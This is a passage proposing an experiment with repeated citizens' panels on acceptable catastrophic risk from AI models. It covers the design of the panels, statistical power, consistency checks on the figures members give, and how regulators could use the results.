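An organiser could find out how stable these answers are by running many panels at once. Suppose 16 panels of 30 people, drawn by lot from the same population, consider the same imaginary AI model with the same benefits. Half the panels give probabilities as percentages and half as "1 in X". Within each half, some panels hear mainly from witnesses who think the risk is high and others from witnesses who think it is low. Each panel produces all five kinds of answer, in an order that varies between panels. Members privately record their figures before and after discussion, and another 480 people answer the same questions without meeting.

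The organiser would have to compare panels rather than individuals, because members of a panel influence each other's answers. If 10% of the variation in answers lies between panels, the 480 members provide only as much information as about 123 independent people (480 ÷ [1 + 29 × 0.1]). If the panels' limits typically differ from their average by a factor of ten, the trial could measure the effect of the format to within a factor of about 12 in either direction. It would detect a thousandfold effect but could easily miss a threefold one.

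Several checks would show whether members meant their numbers:

- A limit of 1% over ten years should roughly match a limit of 0.1% a year.
- A limit for 20 similar models together should be about 20 times the limit for one.
- The limit should be stricter for extinction than for an event that kills a million people.
- Members should reject an imaginary model whose stated risk is ten times their limit, and allow one whose risk is a tenth of it.

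The organiser should put the alternative versions of a question to separate, randomly chosen groups, and report any refusals alongside the results.

Three teams of evaluators could test whether the limit is checkable by applying it independently to the same real model. A regulator should also state in advance how it would respond to each possible result. Six months later, the organiser would privately ask both the members and the people who never met for their figures again. If a major AI accident happened in between, both groups might change their answers, and comparing them would show how much of the change came from the news.

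A factor of ten would be a reasonable margin for judging whether a panel's limit is stable. HSE's limits for intolerable and broadly acceptable risk are a factor of 100 apart, so a figure accurate to within a factor of ten can still help to place a risk in the right region. The case for a numerical threshold would be stronger if most panels came within that range of each other, if changing the format and the witnesses moved the limit by less than that, and if most members gave similar figures six months later. The evaluators would also have to agree on whether the model exceeded the limit.

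Regulators would have strong reason to doubt a panel's number if asking in percentages produced limits a thousand times higher than asking in "1 in X" did, or if members set the same limit for a million deaths as for extinction. If the panels were consistent but the evaluators disagreed, the money should go into better risk models before another panel. If the numbers varied wildly but most panels asked for similar conditions, a regulator should adopt the conditions and leave the number out.
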